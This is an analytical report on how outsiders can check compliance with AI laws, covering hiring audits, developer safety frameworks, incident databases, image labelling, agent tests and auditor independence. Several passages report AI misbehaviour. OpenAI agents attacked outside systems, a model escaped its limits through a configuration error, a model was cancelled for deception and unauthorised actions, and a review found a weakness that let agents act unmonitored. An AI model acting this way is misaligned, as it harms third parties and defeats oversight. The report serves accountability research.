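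When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. Two others supplied audits that the students had missed. One company said that, to comply, it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, which a search for audit reports would not reveal. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University students, so it may not represent other kinds of work.

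The published audits can't show how biased hiring software in the city is, because companies may be more likely to publish good results. Auditors compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8, and American regulators commonly treat anything lower as a possible sign of discrimination. Nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. But in a companion study, audit firm employees said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, fail that test, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a bad result could invite a discrimination lawsuit, which may cost more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day.

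A compute threshold leaves companies less room to decide that a law doesn't apply to them, although they still calculate the compute themselves. New York could reduce the ambiguity by requiring every large employer to declare which hiring tools it uses and to explain why if it thinks the law doesn't cover them. Failing to file a declaration would then breach the law, and investigators could check a sample of the claimed exemptions.

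### The same 32 companies, checked twice

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary of the review, reports that the department had checked the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

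The department's records implied that 31 of the 32 companies, or 97%, had complied. If each of the auditors' 17 problems belonged to a different company, the figure would be 47%. It could be higher, since one company might have several problems and some might turn out not to be breaches. Both figures are based on the same company documents, so they differ only because of who read them and how. The auditors found that the department hadn't used its own workbook for such checks or consulted the city's technology office.

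The department relied mainly on complaints to find breaches, and *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints in the law's first months. Some people may have tried to complain without getting through. When the Comptroller's auditors tested the city's telephone hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools were misdirected and never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints, so a rise in complaints wouldn't necessarily mean that more employers were breaking the law.

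### When a company writes its own rule

California's SB 53 has a different weakness, which is that large AI developers write their own safety frameworks and people disagree about what the text requires. Since January 2026, these developers have had to publish a framework and follow it or face fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. There are few such developers, so it's fairly clear who must have a framework.

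The first public dispute came within weeks, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it classed as "high" risk in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating should have triggered special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

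OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the extra safeguards were required only for models that combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work alone for long periods, and that this model hadn't shown such autonomy in tests. It conceded that the framework's wording on this was "ambiguous", though Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought it was clear. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. So even if everyone accepted its reading of the framework, outsiders couldn't be sure that the model was exempt.

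The state's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation at the time. If the state never brings a case, that won't show whether officials cleared OpenAI or never investigated.

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the Midas Project's complaints against other developers. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026, an updated version of its Deep Think product scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied because the product ran on that model. It later added that it had run further evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch, but outsiders have only Google's statement as evidence of those evaluations.

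xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. It said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. This happened before SB 53 took effect, so it didn't breach that law, but it is the New York problem again, with a company deciding which of its products a rule covers.

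The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules and chose these cases to support its argument. The cases are still useful because anyone can compare the companies' frameworks with their replies. They suggest that when a company writes its own rule, much of the disagreement is about what the rule means and what it covers, and more documents from that company may not resolve it.

A developer can also make its legal obligations easier to meet. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. If that is right, an auditor could find that Anthropic fully complied with this framework and still learn little about safety.

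SB 53 requires developers to report confidentially every quarter on catastrophic risks from using their models internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that a developer could understate risks if nobody outside can check its reports, but also argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead. A false report stays on file, and officials can use it later if someone independently discovers the truth, as atmospheric scientists did with CFC-11.

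### Changes that nobody announces

To hold a developer to its framework, outsiders also have to notice when the framework changes. SB 53 requires large developers to justify material changes, but not to list everything they changed.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every available version of twelve developers' frameworks, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions, and checked each material change against what the developer had said about the revision. The developers' changelogs and announcements clearly identified 36% of the material changes, mentioned 34% too vaguely for a reader to know what had changed or in which direction, and omitted 30%.

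Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. If vague mentions count as unannounced, developers failed to announce 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. That pattern is consistent with developers preferring to announce good news, although the people who write a changelog may not know about every edit.

A marked-up copy that shows every edit lets readers see what a company changed. Anthropic has published one for each recent revision of its voluntary policy. Its legal compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the website that hosted them, so outsiders can't check whether the changelog is complete. Zhu also found nine cases in which developers had replaced a document with a different text under the same version label or at the same address. Saving copies now would let outsiders check compliance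 later, even if a developer replaces or withdraws the original.

It is more certain that the problem exists than that the percentages are right. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding, and only Zhu coded any of it by hand. Repeated runs of the model mostly agreed, but they may share the same mistakes. The percentages also depend on how finely Zhu divided the text, because counting one unannounced change as three raises the share of changes that went unannounced.

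### What the EU's rules have produced so far

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show how they will meet their duties under the AI Act. Outside checks have so far covered only parts of the code or of the Act.

The Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, on a standard form, so that people such as copyright holders can enforce their rights. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for these summaries and had found five by 12 January 2026. None came from a major developer, although many major developers had released updated models.

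This is unusually strong evidence of poor compliance, because the duty applies to almost every developer and the summary must appear alongside the model. It isn't conclusive, because older models have longer to comply and a developer might argue that an updated model is only a new version of an old one. The search took place before enforcement began, so repeating it now would show whether enforcement makes a difference. Even a complete summary would show only what the developer says it used.

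Signing the code seems to be a weak indicator of how open a company is. In the transparency index, signatories scored slightly higher than other companies. *MÖVE* (2026), a German assessment of AI models for use in government, also found signatories' models only marginally better documented. In both studies the advantage came mostly from information for people who use the models, such as licences and intended uses. *MÖVE* notes that the rules are aimed more at training data, energy use and efforts to reduce bias, where signatories did not have that advantage. Even the small difference might exist because more open companies were more willing to sign.

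Smaller developers say little about how they comply. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) found 1,394 descriptions that mentioned the AI Act on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In 1,128 of them (81%), the mention was mostly a short statement of who was responsible for compliance and didn't explain how anyone complied. A developer can comply without naming the Act, so this isn't a count of breaches.

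### More incidents, or more reports?

Incident reports are harder to judge than safety frameworks, because an outsider can't look for a missing report without knowing that an incident occurred. Schwab and colleagues cite the AI Incident Database, a public collection that recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, but they warn that such collections are incomplete.

The 55% rise in recorded incidents from 2024 to 2025 could reflect more incidents, more complete recording, or both. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents in 2024, so the database recorded 23.3% of them. If it recorded the same share in 2025, the true number rose to about 1,550. If the true number stayed at 1,000, the share recorded rose to 36.2%.

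Public databases of AI failures depend heavily on news coverage. They are useful for finding examples of a kind of failure but poor at showing how common it is, because journalists are more likely to hear about a chatbot that insults a celebrity than about a fault that a company quietly fixed. If a database has no reports about a company, its products may be safe, few people may use them, or nobody may be looking for faults.

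### Estimating what neither list contains

Comparing two incomplete lists of incidents can show roughly how many are missing from both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose a public database has 60 incidents from one year and a regulator has 40, of which 12 are the same. The database therefore contains 12 of the regulator's 40, or 30%. If it is equally good at finding all other incidents, its 60 are also 30% of the total:

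total = first list × second list ÷ incidents on both = 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200

Together the lists contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different incidents, so about 112 are on neither.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. This is rarely true, because both lists are more likely to include famous incidents than obscure ones. This increases the overlap and makes the lists look more complete than they are, so the estimate of the total number of incidents is too low.

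Here is how far off it could be. Suppose there were really 440 incidents, 40 well known and 400 obscure:

| | True number | In the database | On the regulator's list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Obscure | 400 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 440 | 60 | 40 | 12 |

Within each row, the lists are independent, and the formula gives the right answer: 20 × 20 ÷ 10 = 40 and 40 × 20 ÷ 2 = 400. Applied to the totals, it gives 200, less than half the true figure of 440. Researchers can therefore improve the estimate by grouping incidents by publicity before comparing the lists. The estimate for obscure incidents would still be very rough, because it rests on two matches. With three matches it would be 267, and with one it would be 800.

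Other errors push the estimate up. If one list covers mainly the United States and the other mainly Europe, few incidents will appear on both, even if each list is nearly complete for its own region. Two entries may also describe the same incident so differently that nobody matches them. Missing three of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 200 to 267. The estimate still excludes incidents that had no chance of reaching either list, such as a theft that the company never noticed.

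### What official reports can add

A legal duty to report can reveal incidents that never make the news. But an official count covers only what the law defines as an incident, which under California's SB 53 mostly means death, injury or very large losses. Schwab and colleagues cite an analysis that found the law doesn't require companies to report near misses and has no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. Researchers would most need data on near misses because disasters are so rare.

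Some near misses become public anyway. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people in 19 cases across ten test runs. SB 53 would probably not require an American developer to report similar events in its tests unless they caused that kind of harm. A year with no official reports could therefore include many such cases.

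Employees may know about incidents that their company hasn't reported. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who raises one. The number of concerns would be hard to interpret, since a company whose staff trust the channel will probably receive more.

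Outsiders can't use the two-list method to test how complete California's official reports are, because anonymous totals don't show which incidents also appear in a public database. The EU's reports wouldn't make a good second list, because EU law defines serious incidents differently. California's Office of Emergency Services sees the original reports, so it could compare them with a public database and publish the number of matches without naming any company. It would have to limit the public list to incidents that meet the legal definition, and it could then ask developers about any they hadn't reported.

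## Do limits on deployment hold in practice?

Outsiders can check many limits on deployment without asking the company for documents, because anyone with an account can test a chatbot or image generator on public sale, whereas outsiders can't inspect an incident that nobody reported. How much they can learn from these tests depends on what the rule limits.

| Limit on | What outsiders can test | What only the provider's records show |
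|---|---|---|
| Whether a model is released | Whether it is on sale or free to download | Whether staff use it inside the company, and why the company held it back |
| Who may use it | Whether a test account from an excluded country or age group gets in | How many excluded people already have accounts |
| What it may do | Whether it refuses a list of forbidden requests | How often real users make such requests and get answers |
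| How its output is labelled | Whether a newly made image has a label | What share of all output leaves with a label |

Outsiders can usually tell that a limit fails, but not how often in ordinary use. When Italy blocked ChatGPT, for example, anyone there could see the block, but researchers had to infer from search and network data that people were bypassing it.

### How many image generators mark their output?

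Labelling is the easiest limit to test, because the tester only has to generate a picture and examine the file. A visible label might be a logo in the corner. A machine-readable mark, which software can find, can be metadata (text stored in the file alongside the picture) or an invisible watermark (a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels that a detector recognises).

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators found through Google, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face. They asked each one for at least two pictures, one of a PhD student and the other usually a fake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then ran detection tools on the files and read each provider's documentation.

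Nineteen of the 50 generators (38%) used some machine-readable mark. Five of those marked only some of their images, so 14 (28%) did it consistently. Only four (8%) always put a visible label on the fake photograph. Another five had visible labels that users could avoid by changing a setting or paying for a subscription.

Of the ten systems whose companies ran their own models, eight used machine-readable marks, compared with 11 of the other 40. Many apps use models from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. Both companies build invisible watermarks into some of their models, but Rijsbosch and colleagues couldn't find the watermark in many of those apps. So a developer can mark its own output while the same model produces unmarked pictures elsewhere.

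The 38% is a share of systems, not of images. ChatGPT and Gemini both marked their images and presumably make far more of them than most of the apps, so the share of AI images with a mark was probably higher. The tools could detect only watermarks that have a public detector. Meta, for instance, says it uses an invisible watermark but hasn't released the software that finds it. If a provider used such a watermark without disclosing it, the study would have counted that provider as having none.

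These figures are a baseline rather than a compliance rate, because no legal duty in the EU or California applied yet. They are valuable because most AI rules have no baseline to compare with. The detection tool is public, so anyone can repeat the test.

### A labelling law that changed after eight weeks

The California AI Transparency Act took effect in early August 2026, and the EU's first labelling duties began the same weekend (Maxwell, 2026, *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*). The Californian law covered generators with more than a million monthly users (La Nación, 2026, *California AI Transparency Act*). Their providers had to embed hidden data about each image's origin, offer users a visible label, and supply a free tool for checking whether an image came from their system. Each violation carried a penalty of $5,000 per day.

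On 30 September, California amended the law, effective immediately. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the law now covers any generator that the public in California can use, whatever its size. Providers no longer have to offer a visible label. They must still embed the hidden data where technically feasible, and it must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove.

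The amendment makes compliance rates before and after it hard to compare. Suppose 18 of 20 large providers complied in August, and the amendment extended the rules to 80 small ones, of which 20 comply. The rate would fall from 90% to 38% without any company changing what it does. A researcher would have to report the original 20 separately.

There is little evidence yet on compliance. By mid-August, Gonzalez (2026) had reported in *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* that detection tools were missing. World Journal's *AI假圖、假聲更難藏 加州新法上路要求植入「數位身分證」* reports that Google, Anthropic and Meta had not replied when asked how they would comply. But their lack of reply doesn't show that they are breaking the law, and Google already had its own watermark, SynthID. Nobody seems to have published a count of which providers comply.

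Repeating the 2025 test on the same 50 generators would show whether more of them now add machine-readable marks. A rise from 38% to, say, 80% would be a clear change, but the test couldn't separate California's effect from the EU's, because both sets of duties began together and most of these services are available in both places. Some companies may also have added marks before the laws required them.

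### A label that nobody sees

State Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the Californian law, said voters and consumers deserve "better tools to understand what they're seeing online" (EIN Presswire's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026)). The 2025 test measured only whether images had a label at the start. To help people understand what they're seeing, the label must also still be there when they see the image, and it must change what they believe.

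Labels often disappear when someone reposts an image. Of the 19 generators that used machine-readable marks, 12 used metadata, which social media platforms often strip to save bandwidth and protect privacy. Anyone can crop out a visible label in the corner. A watermark in the pixels is more likely to survive reposting, but it helps only if the platform or the viewer has the right detector.

An outsider could measure how often marks survive on each platform by uploading 100 marked images, downloading them again and counting the marks that remain. From 1 January 2027, California will require large platforms to detect and keep data about an image's origin, so running the test in December 2026 and again in February 2027 would give a simple before-and-after comparison.

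Measuring how labels affect belief requires an experiment. Researchers could show everyone the same pictures, choose at random who sees the labels, and ask which of the pictured events really happened. They should include unlabelled fakes, because labels may help people spot labelled fakes but also get them used to trusting any picture without a label.

Hidden data can't affect viewers unless they or their software check for it. The experts cited by World Journal give the example of a phone scammer who uses AI to imitate a relative in trouble. Someone who panics and sends money is unlikely to verify the audio first.

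Suppose 80 of every 100 fake images have a mark when created, half of those marks survive reposting, and a quarter of viewers notice a surviving mark and believe it. On average, a viewer then has a 10% chance of recognising a fake by its mark (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25), although a compliance study would report 80%.

### Testing AI agents against EU law

Limits on what a model may do need a different kind of test, because the tester has to create a situation in which the model might break the rule. *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance* (2026), by the Dutch non-profit Aithos Research Foundation, describes such tests of 12 models acting as agents, meaning they could use tools such as email and customer records.

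The test has ten invented scenarios, each tied to a provision of the AI Act or of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In one, a low-battery warning worries an elderly customer, and the agent has instructions to try to sell every customer an upgrade. A second AI model plays the customer and steers the conversation so that the agent can do its job only by breaking the provision. Three more models compare the transcript with the law and decide whether the agent passed. Human reviewers, including lawyers, checked the verdicts and corrected some of them. The AI judges and the human reviewers agreed 96.7% of the time.

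Over more than 3,000 runs, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, obeyed the law 54% of the time. The business magazine Raconteur lists GPT-5.5 at 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10% and Kimi K2.6, the lowest, at 7%. No model passed the scenario with the elderly customer, or one in which a manager asks for an assessment of employees' emotional engagement based on their messages. MolTrust (2026) reports that the newer Claude Opus 4.8 had raised the best score to 63% by 8 June.

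A score of 54% doesn't mean that Claude breaks the law in 46% of its work. The rate in real use depends on two things:

violation rate = share of tasks where the law gets in the way × share of those where the agent breaks it

Aithos built every scenario so that the law was an obstacle to the agent's task. If that were true of one in 1,000 tasks in real use, and the agent broke the law in 46% of those cases, the violation rate would be 0.046%, or 460 per million tasks. If it were true of one in 20, the rate would be 2.3%. The test doesn't show which rate is closer to the real one.

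The 46% could also be quite different in real use. A careful company might instruct its agents to obey the law, which Aithos didn't do. The model playing the customer could read the agent's private reasoning, which ordinary customers can't do, and use it to get around the agent's objections. Companies may also require a person to approve an email before it goes out. But a careless or dishonest company could give its agents worse instructions than any in the test. Aithos warns that its scores don't predict behaviour in real deployments.

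The average also depends on which scenarios the testers choose. If all ten count equally, the two that no model passed limit the top score to 80%. Adding two scenarios that every model passes would raise Claude Opus 4.7's score from 54% to 62% with no change to the model.

Legality can depend on context too. In one scenario, a manager asks an agent to rank employees for promotion, which may or may not be lawful depending on what data the agent uses and what the manager does with the ranking. Ojas Rege of the software company OneTrust told Raconteur that the way an organisation uses an otherwise compliant model can break these laws. OneTrust sells tools for managing this, so he has an interest in making that claim, but the AI Act does put its duties on the companies that provide and use AI, not on the model.

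The results are still good evidence that companies can't rely on a model to refuse an illegal task. The comparison between models is also fair, since all of them were tested on the same scenarios. Running each scenario with and without an instruction to obey the law would make the test more useful for judging rules. Aithos plans to test explicit instructions of this kind.

### Measuring how people use AI

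To know how much harm a limit prevents, researchers need to know how often people make requests it forbids, which only the provider can count directly. Testers who send a chatbot 300 forbidden requests and get 300 refusals can conclude, by the rule of three, that it probably answers fewer than 1% of such requests. That could still mean up to ten answers a day if users make 1,000 such requests daily, or up to 10,000 if they make a million.

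Outsiders can estimate use indirectly in several ways. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a March 2026 report by NIST, the US standards agency. The report found that monitoring after release was much less developed than testing before release, and that even the basic methods and vocabulary for monitoring were still at an early stage.

Web traffic figures show roughly how many people visit a chatbot's site and from which countries. They often miss people who use a phone app and businesses that connect their own software directly to the model. They can also place users who hide their location in the wrong country. After a country bans a chatbot, measured traffic from that country could therefore fall to almost nothing while many people there continue to use it.

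Download counts are available for models whose weights are public. One download may come from a student who never opens the file, or from a company that uses it to serve a million customers. Automated systems may inflate the count by fetching the same model repeatedly, while copies that people pass to each other aren't counted. Download counts are therefore better evidence that people can get a model than that they use it.

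A survey of what people use AI for can cover every provider at once. But people forget, don't always know that a product contains AI, and may not admit to something forbidden. Surveys are particularly bad at measuring rare uses. If 1% of people use AI for some banned purpose, and 1% of everyone else mistakenly says they do, the survey result will be about 2%, twice the true figure.

Repeated test queries can show when a limit started, weakened or stopped working. Testers send the same requests every week, several times each because the answers vary, and record how many get through. These tests don't measure how people use the product. The testers' requests may also be easier to refuse than those of a user who keeps rewording the question.

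The provider has the most complete data on its own product. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published studies based on real conversations, which no outsider could have done. But the provider chooses the period, the categories and which customers to leave out. Software usually sorts the conversations, because nobody could read millions of them. If both this software and the company's safety filter fail to recognise a kind of harmful request, those requests will get past the filter and also be missing from the study. These studies also can't show whether people who leave because of a limit move to a competitor.

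These sources are most informative when they conflict. Suppose a provider bans children and then reports 60% fewer users under 18, but a survey finds that as many children use the chatbot as before. Children most likely lied about their age, which neither source would have shown by itself.

### OpenAI's pauses and its cancelled release

All of these methods need a product that people can use. In 2026, OpenAI announced limits on models that the public couldn't use, so outsiders had far less to examine.

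OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, committed the company to pausing development if a model reached the policy's "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might have reached that level. It also cited a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems.

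OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller-scale training continued, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said it stopped training its most capable models and strengthened its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that on 1 October it resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference", meaning use of the models inside the company. OpenAI told the public this on 23 October, about three weeks later.

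In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model hadn't met its standards for staying within what users had authorised or for telling them what it had done, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which relays a Reuters report. Moon (2026) cites a similar New York Times account in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

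Outsiders could confirm that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't on sale, but not why, because they can't test a model that isn't available. The stated reason, that the model was more deceptive than the last one, is fairly believable because it is embarrassing to admit, especially just before a developer conference. But a company might also prefer to blame safety when a model is too expensive or not good enough to sell.

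Neither of the two apparent outside confirmations of the August pause shows that OpenAI stopped any training. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plans to delay Astra (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)), which confirms only what OpenAI told the government. The other is OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental body's public database of AI incidents. The entry is an AI-generated summary of a press article, so it adds no new evidence.

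The closest thing to an outside check was a pilot review of OpenAI's safeguards earlier in the year. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups said they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

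That review didn't test whether training had stopped, and nobody outside OpenAI appears to have published such a test since. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. By then, training had been running again for more than six weeks.

### Why a pause is harder to see than a release

Millions of people can confirm a model's release within hours, but only the company's staff and perhaps its cloud providers can directly observe a pause in training. Outsiders would have to detect that training had stopped inside a building they can't enter.

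The building would look the same from above, and its electricity use might not change either, because the company can give the idle chips other work, such as answering customers' questions. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to distinguish from ordinary use because the model spends much of its time generating answers in both.

The pause wouldn't be visible in the finished model either. A developer could finish the training run 11 days later, which nobody outside would notice unless it had published a schedule. If it finished a 90-day run on time instead, the model would have had about 12% less of that training, a difference far too small for outside estimates of training compute to detect.

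Even an inspector who could see every chip would need to know exactly what the company had promised. In August, OpenAI paused one kind of training on some models while continuing smaller runs and evaluations. An inspector who found a training run would need to know the model, the kind of training and whether the company intended to release the result. Most of that information is in the company's own job records and plans.

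Those records could settle much of the question. A cluster's job log lists what ran and when. If the logs showed no training of the paused models from 20 September to 1 October, and the developer had saved no new copies of them in that period, that would be decent evidence of a real pause. The evidence would be stronger if the assessor had collected the records during the pause, before anyone had time to edit them, and had checked that the logs covered every cluster.

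Internal deployment is hard to observe for the same reason. A company can keep a model unreleased while thousands of copies write code or run experiments for its staff. Outsiders can't send the model test queries, and its use doesn't appear in web traffic, downloads or surveys. Developers send California confidential reports on the risks of internal use, but they write those reports themselves.

Outsiders get evidence about an internal model when it affects someone else's computers. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and those organisations can look for it in their own server logs, which OpenAI doesn't control. These logs cover only agents that reached outside systems, so they can't show what a model did inside OpenAI's own systems.

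## Who can be trusted to do the measuring?

Employers in New York choose the auditors who check their hiring software, and OpenAI decides which outsiders may examine its safeguards. An auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient with the client. A field experiment on factory pollution in India tested how much this incentive matters and what happens when someone else chooses the auditor.

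### Auditors who reported what the factories wanted

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, ordered the factories most likely to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Most of them hired and paid a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution in the plant's air and water, and send a report to the state regulator. The safeguards on paper included a ban on any firm auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

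*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The team and the regulator tried a different arrangement at a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors who came closest to the colleges' readings got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

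A 20% chance of a repeat check adds up over many visits, as with random checks of a training run. If the checks were independent, an auditor who invented the figures for ten visits would have about an 89% chance of facing at least one repeat check.

To see how honest auditors were under the normal arrangement, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of the other plants. The auditors there had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in the air, including 73% just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found that 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings in these audits falsely showed compliance.

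The new arrangement cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firm reported more honestly when it didn't depend on the plant for its fee, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants with the new arrangement also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much the readings vary) lower than the comparison group's. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This result is less certain than the one about honesty, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11 standard deviations, which is borderline statistically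 significant.

Honest reports could lower pollution only because the regulator sometimes acted on what it knew. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of these plants. It kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, which probably explains why they reduced their pollution the most.

### What carries over to AI

The experiment can't show which change made auditors honest, because every plant in the treatment group got randomly assigned auditors, central payment, a higher fee and repeat checks together. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. The pollution auditors reported at these plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, after falling through the previous year. But the researchers didn't randomise the bonus, so something else may have changed at the same time.

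Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. Repeat checks do little if a plant can still look for a lenient auditor next year. An assigned auditor may still take a bribe if nobody checks the readings, and may skip the measurements if the fee doesn't cover them. So the evidence from Gujarat would give little support to a law that only moved AI evaluators' pay to a central fund.

The whole package would also be harder to copy for AI, because two competent evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a model would deceive its users. A college could sample the same chimney ten days later with the same kind of instrument and expect a similar answer. Paying AI evaluators to agree with a second evaluator could therefore reward conformity instead of accuracy. It is also "very difficult" to make sure that results mean much outside the settings tested, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research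 says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, but only a handful of groups can examine a frontier model. Random assignment protects less when the same few evaluators will work with the same few developers repeatedly. An AI evaluator may also need access to the developer's most valuable secrets, whereas the pollution auditors needed only a sample from a pipe.

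Independence doesn't make up for a lack of skill, either. New York City's enforcement department was independent of the employers whose bias audits it checked, yet it missed most of the potential problems that the state's auditors found.

### Who chooses, who pays and who can publish

An evaluator can be independent in one respect but not in another. Useful questions for comparing arrangements are who selects the evaluator, who pays, what access the evaluator gets, who may publish, and what happens after a bad finding.

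Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies usually do, the arrangement will be the same one that failed in Gujarat, though the auditors might be better. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify AI developers and giving certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Developers who can choose among certifiers will be tempted to look for the easiest one. AB 1405, a bill from the same session, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register would provide the list of names needed to assign auditors at random, though it wouldn't remove the conflict of interest by itself.

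The European Commission has the strongest legal position. Since August 2026, it has been able to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, demand the source code, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. So far, it has preferred talks and written questions.

In a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, six companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". According to NPR, they were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) noted that the arrangements for funding, access and reporting were still undecided.

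Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already pledged to admit "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company for a time. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same, with "employee-like access". Anthropic announced in mid-October that it had admitted six researchers from METR. OpenAI followed on 16 November with pilots by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | Gujarat experiment | European Commission | White House accord | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four pilots |
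|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the measurer? | Researchers, at random | The Commission | The company | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | A central fund | The Commission | Left open | METR takes no fee, as a rule | METR takes no fee, as a rule |
| What access? | Plant visits and samples | Whatever the Commission can legally demand | Left open | Close to an employee's, with exceptions | A set scope for each evaluator |
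| Who may publish? | The auditor reports to the regulator | The Commission, within limits on trade secrets | Left open | METR, with limited redactions | The evaluators, with limits that vary |
| What follows from a bad finding? | Fines, closure or loss of power and water | Orders, fines or limits on sale | No set penalty | No set penalty | No set penalty |

Only the arrangements in the first two columns let someone other than the company choose the measurer, and only they attach a legal penalty to the result. The voluntary arrangements are faster, though. Within two months of the accord, evaluators had started or were about to start work inside two of the six companies.

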